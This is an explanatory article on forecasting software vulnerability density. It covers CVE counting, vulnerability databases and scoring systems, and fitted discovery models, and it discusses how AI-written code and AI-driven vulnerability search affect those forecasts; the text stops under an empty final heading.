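# Forecasting software vulnerability density as AI-generated code spreads

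## Vulnerabilities, density and what the public record counts

Software of any size contains mistakes, and those that let an attacker read, change or shut down something they shouldn't have access to are called vulnerabilities. Vulnerability forecasting means estimating how many vulnerabilities a body of code contains, how many will become public in a given period, and how many attackers will use. Its methods come from software reliability engineering, where engineers predict failures from past ones. AI now complicates these forecasts because models write a growing share of the world's code and also find flaws in it.

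### What counts as one vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Behaviour with no such security impact should not count. For example, if an online shop lets customers open their invoices by number, a page that prints the date in the wrong format has an ordinary bug. The page has a vulnerability if it never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who is logged in, because anyone can then read everyone else's invoices by changing the number in the address bar.

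Vulnerabilities are harder to count than to define. The main test in the rules is whether a maker can fix two problems independently. If the shop's programmers forgot the ownership check on both the invoice page and the address page, each page needs its own repair, so there are two vulnerabilities. If both pages call one shared function that lacks the check, there is one. A flawed library inside forty products also gets a single identifier. The count therefore depends partly on how programmers organised the code, and partly on who is counting. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, traced a memory flaw in Firefox 13 through three databases and found one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in Mozilla's bug tracker and three in the US national database.

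### Density, known and latent

A raw count can make small programs look more secure simply because they have less code, so researchers divide by size. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, 2005) defines vulnerability density as the number of vulnerabilities per thousand source lines. Nobody knows the full number, so the paper separates known density, which covers the vulnerabilities found so far, from the density of those still hidden, here called latent density. The two add up to the total density. The latent stock is the number of hidden vulnerabilities.

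Suppose people have found 50 vulnerabilities in a program of 500,000 lines. Its known density is 0.1 per thousand lines, however many remain undiscovered. If those 50 are nine in ten of all its vulnerabilities, about six remain and latent density is roughly 0.01. If they are one in ten, 450 remain and latent density is 0.9.

In Windows data that Alhazmi and colleagues collected in January 2005, Windows XP had 0.0022 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, compared with 0.0037 for the older Windows 98. The researchers attributed the difference to XP being newer, with many of its vulnerabilities still undiscovered. Windows NT 4.0, a server system, had a known density of 0.0112, about three times that of Windows 95. The researchers suggested that more of a server's code is exposed to the outside world, or that testers had worked harder on it. Known density alone does not show whether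 NT 4.0 had more vulnerabilities or testers had found a larger share of them.

Published densities differ enormously. For version 6.0 of Tomcat, a widely used web server, *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) gives an observed density of 0.07, close to the worked example, counting only flaws rated moderate or important. The paper's model had predicted 0.006. Walden, Doyle and colleagues studied fourteen open-source PHP web applications and measured an overall density of 8.88 per thousand lines in 2006 and 3.30 in 2008. Individual applications ranged from 0 to 121.4 in 2006. The overall figure for 2008 is a thousand times the one for Windows 95, but this does not show a thousandfold difference in safety, because the studies differ in what they counted, the kind of software they examined and how hard anyone had looked for flaws.

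Vulnerability density also depends on how many lines the code takes up. If a programmer or a model writes the same function with the same flaw in twice as many lines, the density halves but the code is no safer. Density and totals can also move in opposite directions. Walden and colleagues found fewer security problems in total by the end of the two years they studied, but density had risen in eight of the fourteen applications.

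Security experts have long disagreed about how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. Each repair makes code noticeably safer if vulnerabilities are sparse but hardly matters if they are dense. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes the security researcher Dan Geer, who thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them, and Bruce Schneier, who thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the easy ones still helps. The paper argues that a complete list is probably unattainable.

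*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) proves that a single program can generate infinitely many vulnerabilities. The program starts with eleven and writes a new module containing five more each time it runs, so after *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k*. But the count grows only because the code grows, while vulnerability density stays roughly constant. The proof does not show how many vulnerabilities there are in a fixed half-million lines of code.

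*Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) describes a more practical way to estimate how many flaws remain hidden, using two independent searches. For example, one team finds 50 flaws and leaves them in place, and a second team then finds 40, including 20 of the first team's 50. This suggests that the second team found about 40% of all the flaws, which implies a total of 100. Together the teams have found 70, so 30 are still hidden. The estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both teams find the same easy flaws, the overlap is too large and the estimate of hidden flaws is too small.

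### The life of a flaw

The missing ownership check can pass through seven stages, each with its own rate and its own record-keeper.

| Stage | What governs it | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Introduction rate: new vulnerabilities per unit of time | Nobody at the time; the project's version history may later reveal the date |
| Hidden | Removal rate: how often programmers delete or rewrite flawed code without noticing the flaw | Nobody |
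| Found | Discovery rate: the chance per unit of time that someone finds a given latent flaw | The finder, often privately |
| Reported | Reporting rate: the share of found flaws that reach the maker | The maker's bug tracker, often closed to outsiders |
| Given a CVE | Publication rate: new public identifiers per month or year | The organisation that issues the identifier |
| Patched | Repair rate for the maker, installation rate for the users | The maker's release notes; each user's own systems |
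| Attacked | Exploitation rate: vulnerabilities newly used in attacks per year | Government agencies and security firms, in part |

Vulnerabilities can stay hidden for years. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite a study of the operating system OpenBSD in which the median vulnerability survived at least 2.6 years, and a RAND Corporation study that put the average life of a zero-day, a vulnerability attacked before the software's maker knows of it, at 6.9 years. If lifetimes are still similar, a good part of the vulnerabilities made public in a given year are in code written well before that year. Faster discovery would shorten the lag, but it would first reveal many old vulnerabilities.

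There is another delay between issuing an identifier and publishing it, which Leverett and colleagues measured at a median of 51 days. A quarter of identifiers became public within about 29 hours, a quarter took more than 160 days, and the slowest took 17 years. The CVE Program requires the issuing organisation to publish the record within 72 hours, but the 72 hours start only when the organisation publicly discloses the identifier.

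The stages can come in a different order, and many flaws skip some. Attackers may strike before the maker hears of the problem, or they may work backwards from a published patch and hit users who have not installed it, in which case the flaw is called an n-day. Leverett and colleagues cite an analysis in which 80% of exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) existed before the CVE was published, on average 23 days earlier. If the shop in the example were a company's internal ordering tool, its missing check would normally never get a CVE, because the CVE Program advises against identifiers for products that were never publicly available. The same applies to flaws in AI-written code that companies use only internally.

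### The catalogues and the scores

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it and the non-profit MITRE runs it. An entry starts as reserved and then becomes published, or rejected if it turns out to be a duplicate or not a vulnerability.

A CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, is an organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers, usually for its own products or research. CNAs make most of the decisions about what to count, and their practices vary. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset of monthly CVE counts, the Linux project became a CNA in February 2024 and then assigned identifiers to thousands of bug fixes. This raised the CVE totals even though Linux had not suddenly become more dangerous.

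The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST maintains, copies every CVE and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST used to aim to add these details to every CVE, but since 15 April 2026 it has prioritized those that meet certain criteria, because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). The first criterion is evidence of exploitation (The Hacker News, 2026). The other CVEs stay in the database, mostly without the added details, so a forecaster who filters the NVD by product now has less complete data than before.

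CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10 using factors such as an attack's complexity and the privileges it needs. Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. In Epoch AI's data for November 2026, 46% of new CVEs were rated high or critical and another 9% had no score. NIST no longer routinely adds its own score where the CNA has supplied one, so a count of "serious" vulnerabilities depends heavily on vendors' ratings of their own products. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, US federal agencies set patching priorities by a system's exposure, known exploitation, how far an attack could be automated and how much control it would give. They no longer have to use CVSS for this, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA also scheduled its weekly vulnerability bulletin to end on 28 September,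 according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026).

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV, is CISA's list of vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of use in real attacks. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a vulnerability must also have a CVE identifier and a clear remedy. Failed attacks count as evidence, even against a decoy machine, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities.

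The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that produces a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a given vulnerability in the next 30 days, according to CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro*. Empirical Security, which builds the model, announced the June 2026 version in *EPSS V5 Is Here*. That version covers more than 318,000 CVEs, and the firm scored it at 0.633 on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and perfect ranking gets 1. EPSS helps defenders decide what to patch first, but it can only rank vulnerabilities that already have a CVE.

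"Exploited", like "vulnerability", can be defined broadly or narrowly. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reported evidence that around 12,000 vulnerabilities are exploited every month, far more than CISA lists in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. A vulnerability that is attacked continually can be counted every month in the first figure, but it is added to KEV only once. Forecasters therefore have to specify which list their annual forecasts refer to.

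### AI-written code and AI-found vulnerabilities

News reports often confuse AI-written code with AI-found vulnerabilities. AI-written code is code that a model generated wholly or mostly, regardless of who accepted it. An AI-found vulnerability is one that somebody discovered with a model, regardless of who wrote the code. When somebody uses a model to find a mistake that a person made in 2011, the CVE count rises by one, but that increase is not evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

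The number of CVEs rose steeply during 2026. Epoch AI notes that a large jump coincided with the announcement on 7 April of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can search for vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic says that by 22 May the model had identified more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity bugs, not all of them public. This is evidence about the discovery of vulnerabilities rather than their density in code. A CVE record must name an affected product and describe the type or cause of the flaw, but it need not state who or what wrote the faulty lines, so CVE records alone cannot show whether AI-written code is better or worse than the code it replaces.

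### Three things to forecast

A forecast can target latent vulnerability density, disclosures per year or exploited vulnerabilities per year. People who argue about whether software is "getting less secure" are often talking about different measures.

Suppose a million lines of code contain 1,000 latent vulnerabilities and no new code is added. If searchers find 5% of them in a year, they disclose 50. If a better tool lets them find 30%, they disclose 300, six times as many. Once the makers repair those 300, latent density falls from 1.0 to 0.7 per thousand lines, so the code is safer even though disclosures rose. Latent density can just as easily rise without changing the public record, for example when a company fills its internal systems with carelessly generated code.

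Exploitation depends on other factors, including how widely people use the affected software and how much work an attack takes. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite one study estimating that attackers had exploited 2.6% of vulnerabilities and another estimating about 6%. They attribute the gap mainly to timing, since the number of CVEs kept growing while the number exploited stayed rather static, and they expect the share to keep falling. The share can fall solely because more vulnerabilities are disclosed, so a decline doesn't by itself mean that fewer are being exploited. The number exploited could also rise without any change in disclosures if attackers get faster at turning published patches into working attacks before users install the patches.

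## Models that fit a curve to the discovery of vulnerabilities

If searchers find 5% of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, a program that starts with 1,000 yields 50 disclosures in the first year, 47 or 48 in the second, and slightly fewer each year after that. Someone who saw only the yearly disclosures could in principle infer the original 1,000 from the rate of decline. Vulnerability discovery models are formulas for this kind of inference. Each gives the cumulative number of vulnerabilities found in a product by a given time, and an analyst adjusts its parameters until the curve closely fits the historical counts. If one of the parameters is the total number of vulnerabilities, the fitted model estimates the latent stock as well as providing a forecast.

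### The reliability models behind them

Most of the formulas descend from software reliability growth models, which engineers use to predict failures during testing. The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 starts with a program that contains *a* flaws. Testers have the same chance *b* per month of finding any one of them, and nobody adds new ones. If m(t) is the expected number found by month *t*, then a − m(t) remain, and testers find them at the rate

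dm/dt = b(a − m)

The number remaining therefore shrinks by the same proportion every month, from *a* at the start to ae^(−bt) at month *t*. Subtracting this from *a* gives the number found:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Malaiya (2020), in *Quantitative Security*, derives the curve in this way. With a = 100 and b = 0.05, testers find about 5 flaws in the first month, a total of 45 by month 12 and 70 by month 24, when they are finding only 1.5 a month. Real counts scatter around the curve. Goel and Okumoto treated discoveries as a Poisson process, in which they arrive at random at an average rate that changes over time, so a count with an expected value of 45 would typically be six or seven too high or too low.

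The Jelinski-Moranda model has the same parameters but tracks flaws one at a time. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which reviews these models for forecasting outages of machine-learning services, gives the rate at which testers find the *i*-th flaw as Φ(K − (i − 1)), where *K* is the number of flaws at the start. With K = 100 and Φ = 0.05, the rate is 5 a month until the first flaw is found, then 4.95, and 2.5 once 50 have been repaired. The rate drops at each repair and stays constant in between, whereas in Goel-Okumoto it declines smoothly with time.

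Musa and Okumoto dropped the assumption that every flaw is equally easy to find. In their model, each find cuts the discovery rate by the same percentage, so early finds reduce it by more than later ones. This suits a program whose most exposed flaws turn up first. If the rate starts at *r* and falls to re^(−θm) after *m* finds, the cumulative count at time *t* is (1/θ) ln(1 + rθt), which most papers write as β₀ ln(1 + β₁t). The curve keeps flattening but has no upper limit, so it can't be used to estimate the total number of flaws. Alhazmi and Malaiya point out in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* that the exponential and logarithmic curves can give similar short-term projections but very different long-term ones.

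### Versions for vulnerabilities

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, borrowed an argument from thermodynamics. After *t* tests, the chance that the next one exposes a flaw is at most k/t, where *k* is a constant, and he treated this upper limit as the actual value. Simpler reasoning also leads to 1/t. A flaw that searchers find at rate λ is still hidden at time *t* with probability e^(−λt), so it adds λe^(−λt) to the current discovery rate, and that product can never exceed 1/(et) whatever λ is. The easy flaws have gone by then, and the hard ones hardly ever turn up. Anderson also divided by a factor γ, because ordinary users trying out a beta version hit flaws less often than professional testers do. Adding up the rate over time gives

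Ω(t) = (k/γ) ln(Ct)

where Ω is the cumulative number of vulnerabilities and *C* is a constant of integration. The formula has no value at t = 0 and can give negative counts in the first months.

Eric Rescorla tried to fit two curves to vulnerability discoveries in operating systems, as part of studying whether finding vulnerabilities is useful. In his quadratic model, the discovery rate is a straight line, Bt + K, where *K* is the initial rate and *B* is its monthly change, so the cumulative count is Bt²/2 + Kt. If *B* is positive, the discovery rate rises indefinitely, and if *B* is negative, the rate eventually falls below zero, which is impossible. His exponential model is the Goel-Okumoto model in different notation, N(1 − e^(−λt)), where *N* is the total number of vulnerabilities and λ is the chance per month of finding each one. *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007)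 reports that Rescorla could fit neither curve to Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. He could fit both to Red Hat Linux, but did not test whether either would have predicted later data.

The Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic has had the most testing. It adds something that reliability engineers did not need, namely that outsiders' interest in a product rises and falls. Alhazmi and Malaiya assumed

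dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

and solving this gives

Ω(t) = B/(BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

*B* is the total number of vulnerabilities that searchers will eventually find, and *B* − Ω is the number they have yet to find. *A* sets the speed of discovery, and the product *AB* is the monthly growth rate at the start, when almost all the vulnerabilities are still hidden. *C* is the constant of integration and sets the starting point, since Ω(0) = *B*/(*BC* + 1), which is close to 1/*C* when *BC* is large.

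The factor Ω in the first equation, the number of vulnerabilities found so far, stands in for attention, since past finds don't obviously cause new ones. A new operating system has few users and few attackers, then becomes popular, and finally loses users to a successor. The cumulative curve is therefore S-shaped, with a slow start, a nearly straight middle and a plateau. But the formula doesn't measure attention itself, so it can represent only one smooth rise and fall.

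Other researchers have proposed S-shaped curves with different formulas. Joh's Weibull model is γ(1 − e^(−(t/β)^α)), which reduces to the exponential when α = 1 and is S-shaped when α is greater than 1. Younis based a model on the folded normal distribution. Yamada's older reliability model, a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)), rises slowly at first and then approaches the total *a*.

### What twelve months of data can show

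A hypothetical product with B = 100, AB = 0.2 per month and BC = 50 has A = 0.002 and C = 0.5. The curve starts at 100/51, or about 2 vulnerabilities, and reaches 18 at month 12 and 71 at month 24. Discovery is fastest when half the total has been found, at Ω = B/2, which happens when 50e^(−0.2t) = 1, or t = 19.6 months. The slope there is AB²/4, or 5 vulnerabilities a month. Alhazmi and Malaiya give the length of the nearly straight stretch as 2.63/AB, which is about 13 months here, so it runs roughly from month 13 to month 26.

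Now suppose an analyst has only the first 12 months. Early on, BCe^(−ABt) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula shrinks to e^(ABt)/C. *B* has dropped out except as part of the product *AB*. The data can show how fast the count is growing, but they say almost nothing about where it will stop. A product with ten times as many vulnerabilities, B = 1,000, gives nearly the same first year if AB = 0.186 and BC = 509:

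| Month | Found if B = 100 | Found if B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 18.1 | 18.0 |
| 24 | 71 | 146 |
| 36 | 96 | 614 |

The curves stay less than half a vulnerability apart for the whole first year, while random scatter alone would move a count of 18 by about four, so no statistical technique can recover *B* from such data. An analyst would have to estimate *B* from other data, for instance by multiplying the size of the code by the vulnerability density of similar products, as Alhazmi and Malaiya suggest for a starting estimate.

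Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, found a similar problem when fitting a curve to published failure data from an IBM project. A logistic-type curve fitted to 14 days of data bends upwards throughout. Extended to 21 days, the same curve has its turning point at day 14.55, just after the data end. The calculation is correct, but no observation supports the turning point. Huynh also used simulated failure histories with known answers to test a procedure for inferring the number of turning points. In a difficult group of 200 histories, where the turning point lay near the edge of the data, the procedure gave a single answer 22 times and was wrong in 11 of them.

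The same thing happened with real vulnerabilities in Windows XP. When 88 were known, Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted the logistic curve and estimated a total of B = 107.5, which left about 20 to be found. The exponential curve, fitted to the same 88, gave a total of N = 5,629. Both curves comfortably passed the usual test of fit. The exponential's estimates of *N* for Windows 95 and Red Hat Linux also differed from 5,629 by at most one, which is hardly plausible for three such different systems. The data were probably too close to a straight line to determine *N*. When λt is small, N(1 − e^(−λt)) is nearly Nλt, so only the product Nλ affects the fit.

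Malaiya's 2020 lecture lists 728 known vulnerabilities for Windows XP, nearly seven times the logistic model's estimate of 107.5 in total. Part of the excess may come from code that Microsoft added after release, but the estimate was still far too low as a forecast.

### Counting effort instead of months

Calendar time is a poor measure of how hard people have searched for vulnerabilities. Ozment notes that good practice in reliability engineering is to adjust for the number of testers, so that two people searching for one week count the same as one person searching for two weeks. *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software* distinguishes between models based on calendar time, models based on effort, and multivariate models that add factors such as the number of reporters, code reuse and market share.

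Alhazmi and Malaiya's effort-based model replaces months with user-months. For each month they multiply the number of internet users by the share running the system in question, and they add up the results to get the total effort *E*. The rest is Goel-Okumoto again:

Ω = B(1 − e^(−λE))

For Windows 98, the fit gave B = 37 and λ = 0.000505 per million user-months. Half the vulnerabilities should therefore be discovered after about 1,370 million user-months, and all but one after 7,500 million. If a system's popularity doubles, discoveries speed up in calendar time, but the curve drawn against effort keeps its shape. In principle, this is an advantage over the logistic model, which assumes that attention rises and then falls.

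Ozment objected that nobody had shown the number of users to be a good proxy for the number of people searching for vulnerabilities. Researchers may concentrate on software that is fashionable among them or in the news, so the ratio of searchers to users can differ between products and change over time. He knew of no vulnerability database that recorded the effort spent finding each vulnerability, and he doubted there ever would be one, since many finders work outside the company that makes the software.

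### Fit and forecasts on real products

Alhazmi and Malaiya compared five models on Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2. They used a chi-square test, which adds up the squared gaps between curve and data, each divided by the expected count. They rejected a curve when the p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the curve were correct, fell below 0.05. Only the logistic model passed on all three systems, and Anderson's model failed on all three. Which model fit best depended a good deal on the product's age. Windows 95 was near the end of its life, and its data had a clear S-shape that only the logistic could follow. Windows XP was still young, and the quadratic fit it better than the logistic.

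The fits above were to past data, and were made by two of the inventors of one of the models. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2012) tested six models on 17 releases of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer. When every NVD entry that named a release was counted, 55 of the 102 fitted curves failed outright. Anderson's model failed on every release except Internet Explorer 7.

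The researchers then changed the definition of a vulnerability. One dataset kept only NVD entries that linked to a security advisory from the browser's maker. Others required a link to a bug report, or counted the bug reports themselves. For Firefox, half the p-values were above 0.4 with the advisory-confirmed entries, while half were below 0.2 with the other definitions. The same formulas could therefore pass or fail for the same browser depending on which records the researchers counted. The advisory-confirmed data also gave slightly more stable results over time, though that doesn't make them a more complete count of the flaws.

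In their larger study of 2013, Nguyen and Massacci added Safari and two more models, for a total of 30 releases and 96 data sets. They refitted every model each month from the sixth month after release, which produced 32,504 curves. A curve earned one point for a good fit (a p-value of at least 0.80), half a point for an inconclusive one, and nothing for a failure (a p-value below 0.05). They eliminated models that averaged below 0.5. The half point greatly affects the scores. Over the whole data, the logistic model scored 0.58, but it would have scored 0.39 with no credit for inconclusive fits and 0.77 with full credit.

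For the forecasting test they froze each curve at a given month and compared it with what happened later, using the same threshold.

| Age of release | Adequate fit to past data | Adequate forecast 3 months ahead | Adequate forecast 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | All except Anderson's model and the quadratic | Straight line, logistic, logarithmic | None clearly; the straight line was borderline |
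| 13 to 36 months | Logistic, Weibull, folded | Logistic, Weibull, folded | Logistic from about month 18, Weibull and folded from about month 24 |
| 37 to 72 months | None reliably | Not tested | Not tested |

No model was good enough at predicting 24 months ahead, at any age tested. A straight line did best for young browsers, which makes sense because the first year of data gives little indication of the eventual total. The p-values warrant some caution because Nguyen and Massacci applied the chi-square test, which is meant for independent counts, to running totals, in which each month's figure includes all the earlier ones.

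None of the models in either study fit the data for Firefox 1.0. Its vulnerability count rose steadily for 20 months and then stayed almost flat for the next 20, so an analyst at month 40 would have seen a plateau. The count started climbing again after Mozilla had stopped supporting that version. In their 2012 paper, Nguyen and Massacci suggested that researchers were finding flaws in newer versions that shared code with Firefox 1.0, and that these flaws were also counted against it.

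*Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (De Gregorio, 2026) studied 109 security bulletins published between 2011 and 2025 for Qubes OS, an operating system that isolates programs in separate virtual machines. It fitted four models to the number of new bulletins each year, which avoids the problem of running totals. Yamada's S-shaped curve matched the historical counts best, followed by the logistic, while Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto did much worse. The Yamada model estimated an eventual total of 241 bulletins, with a 95% interval of 160 to 729. Since 109 were already out, the interval implies 51 to 620 more.

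De Gregorio then forecast each year from the years before it. Yamada's curve missed by 2.68 bulletins on average, and the mean of the previous three years missed by 2.67. The logistic missed by 4.88, despite coming second in the test of fit. On a second series, which counted individual vulnerabilities, the three-year mean missed by 4.30 and Yamada by 5.91. Each series had only ten forecasts, too few to show that the methods are equally good, and Qubes is one rather unusual product. But these results give little reason to prefer a discovery model to a plain average for forecasting next year's number. Those who forecast the total number of CVEs, such as Leverett and colleagues, mostly work from past publication counts and don't model a pool of hidden flaws.

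### Assumptions that AI puts under strain

The formulas rest on four assumptions that were weak even before AI: the code stays fixed, search effort is steady or at least predictable, all flaws are equally easy to find, and each flaw is found independently of the others.

The models also assume that the code stays fixed. Nguyen and Massacci cite earlier work in which each Firefox version differed from the previous one by at least 30% of its code, and Malaiya reports modifications of 43% for a series of Apache releases and 31% for MySQL. Ozment criticized researchers for combining several versions of a web server, and said that even those who separated the versions ignored the patches within each one. This is the main assumption that AI-written code breaks. If a company generates new modules every week, the total number of vulnerabilities, *B*, is no longer constant, and a plateau in discoveries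 may only mean that new flaws are appearing as fast as old ones are removed. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, argues that the classical models suit stable software and that continuously updated systems need a model that allows for new vulnerabilities being added.

The models can still be used when software keeps gaining new code, if the analyst counts only the vulnerabilities that were present in one release. Ozment did this for the operating system OpenBSD by tracing when each vulnerability entered the code, and he and Stuart Schechter concluded that discovery of the older ones was slowing down. Tracing vulnerabilities this way takes far more work than downloading counts from a database.

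AI search breaks the assumption that search effort is steady. Human effort was never quite steady. In Malaiya's data for 1997 to 2007, 93 of Internet Explorer's 444 disclosures came in December, when an even spread would give 37. But seasonal swings average out over a year, unlike a lasting jump in search capacity. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Compared mainly with Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 36 more vulnerabilities per firm per month after the launch, on top of a previous average of 29. Any curve fitted to the months before the launch would have missed this increase.

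The assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find is false, since some are on a login page and others are in code that runs once a year. Ozment adds that rarely used operations may hold the most flaws, because developers think about them less and testers concentrate on common ones. Attackers reach those operations by deliberately feeding programs abnormal input, so data from ordinary testing may not predict what they will find. AI search changes which flaws are easy to find, because a model that can check a million lines of code equally thoroughly may find an obscure flaw almost as easily as an exposed one.

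Discoveries are not independent when one leads to others. In Ozment's example, a developer makes the same mistake about the size of a memory buffer throughout a program, so anyone who notices it once knows what to look for elsewhere. Discovering a new class of flaw has the same effect on a larger scale. In De Gregorio's data, none of the Qubes bulletins before 2018 concerned leaks through a processor's speculative execution (work it does in advance, in case a program needs it) or related processor updates, but 23 of the 73 from 2018 onwards did.

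AI could make vulnerability discoveries less independent through both the way code is written and the way it is searched for flaws. Many programmers using the same model may make the same mistake in unrelated products, and a search tool can look for copies of a known mistake with little effort. Ozment's remedy is to count a batch of related flaws as one detection event. That may make the statistics valid, but the forecast is then of events, and a second model is needed to estimate how many vulnerabilities each event will bring.

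### Whether measuring effort rescues the models

Defenders of the effort-based approach have a good answer to part of this objection. If AI only increases the amount of searching, the analyst should enter that extra effort into the formula, and the estimated total won't change. Faghani treats AI this way, as a multiplier *k* on the rate at which searchers find each hidden vulnerability.

The reply works when someone knows *k*. In the earlier Goel-Okumoto example, with a = 100 and b = 0.05, 55 flaws remain after month 12. If AI then multiplies the searching by six, the next month's finds rise from fewer than 3 to about 14. An analyst who knows about the sixfold increase still estimates a total of 100, but one who assumes unchanged effort needs about 291 remaining flaws to explain the 14 finds and raises the total to 336.

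Counts from later months would distinguish the two explanations if nothing else changed. With 55 flaws and sixfold effort, the monthly count falls to about 3 by the sixth month, because searchers are quickly running out of flaws to find. With 291 flaws and the old effort, it would still be 11. A burst of AI finds therefore gives some information about how many flaws are still undiscovered, but most of that information comes from how fast the burst fades, and the analyst has to be sure that the searchers haven't moved on to another product.

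Differences in how hard flaws are to find cause larger forecasting errors. Suppose a program has 100 exposed flaws, each with a 5% chance of discovery per unit of effort, and 200 obscure ones, each with a 0.05% chance. After 60 units, searchers have found about 101 flaws, nearly all of them exposed, and the pace has dropped from 5 per unit to about a third of one. The program appears to have only a little over 100 flaws, almost all of them found. Another 600 units of the same searching would raise the count to only 156. But if a new tool finds the obscure flaws as easily as the exposed ones, another 60 units would raise it to about 290. Even a model with correctly measured effort could not have predicted this, because the tool changed what a unit of effort can find. The *B* in an effort-based model is therefore the number of flaws people could practically find with the methods they were using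 when the analyst fitted it.

The version that measures effort in user-months has also performed poorly. It estimated that Windows 98 had 37 vulnerabilities in total, with an almost perfect p-value, but Malaiya's lecture lists 84 known ones. Some of the extra 47 may come from later patches, or from flaws that searchers first noticed in newer versions of Windows, so this isn't a clean test of the effort measure. The Glasswing firms provide a more direct test, because their disclosures more than doubled without a comparable jump in the number of people using their products. A model based on user-months would have shown almost no change in searching.

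AI searches could allow a better measure of effort. Whoever runs one can log how much computing it used, which model it used and which code it covered, far more precisely than anyone logged the hours of human searchers. An analyst could then fit a separate discovery rate for each tool and check whether the estimated total number of vulnerabilities stays the same when the tool changes. If the estimate rises with every new model, the earlier estimates reflected what the tools could find more than how many vulnerabilities the code contained.

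## Models of a code base that keeps growing

The models so far treat a program's flaws as a fixed supply that searchers gradually use up. But people and AI models keep writing new code, and they add new flaws with it. The simplest model that allows for this has one term for the flaws coming in and one for those going out:

dV/dt = λ − bV

*V* is the stock of latent flaws, and *b* is the yearly discovery rate. Here λ is the introduction rate, in flaws per year, although it stood for a discovery rate in some of the earlier formulas. The model assumes that software makers fix every flaw that searchers find. When λ = 0, it reduces to the Goel-Okumoto model.

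The stock stops changing when flaws leave as fast as they arrive, that is, when bV = λ, or V = λ/b. Searchers then find λ flaws a year whatever b is, so better searching has no lasting effect on the yearly number of discoveries. It does reduce the number of hidden flaws and the average time each one stays hidden, which is 1/b years.

### A jump in searching

Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year and *b* is 0.1. The stock settles at 1,000, and searchers find 100 a year. Then a new AI tool raises *b* to 1.0. The stock now heads for 100, and the surplus of 900 shrinks as e^(−t), so 431 flaws remain after a year. Searchers must have found the original 1,000 plus the 100 new ones minus those 431, which is 669. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table:

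| Discoveries in | *b* rises to 1.0 | *b* rises to 1.0 and λ doubles | Only λ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 669 | 706 | 105 |
| Year 2 | 309 | 386 | 114 |
| Year 3 | 177 | 268 | 122 |
| Long run | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Doubling the number of new flaws raises the first-year count by only about 5%, with or without the new tool. With the tool, the count rises by 37, from 669 to 706, while random variation alone would typically move a count of 669 by about 26. A slightly better tool (*b* = 1.1) with no extra flaws also gives 706. The two cases differ more clearly in the second year, with 302 discoveries for the better tool and 386 for the doubled flaws. If searching doesn't improve at all, the yearly count takes about seven years to get halfway from 100 to 200. Early counts are therefore very weak evidence of whether AI-written code is making software worse.

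The ages of the flaws are more informative. Of the 669 found in the first year, 632 were there before the tool arrived and 37 are new. If λ doubles, the number of new flaws found doubles to 74. An analyst who can date each flaw could see the change within a year, even though it hardly affects the total.

The assumption that makers repair everything became doubtful for open-source software in 2026. Anthropic said that its maintainers had become a major bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. If makers in the example can repair only 300 flaws a year, then after 18 months searchers have found 850 flaws and makers have fixed 450. The software then contains 700 flaws, of which 400 are known and 300 are still hidden.

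### Why density can fall while the stock grows

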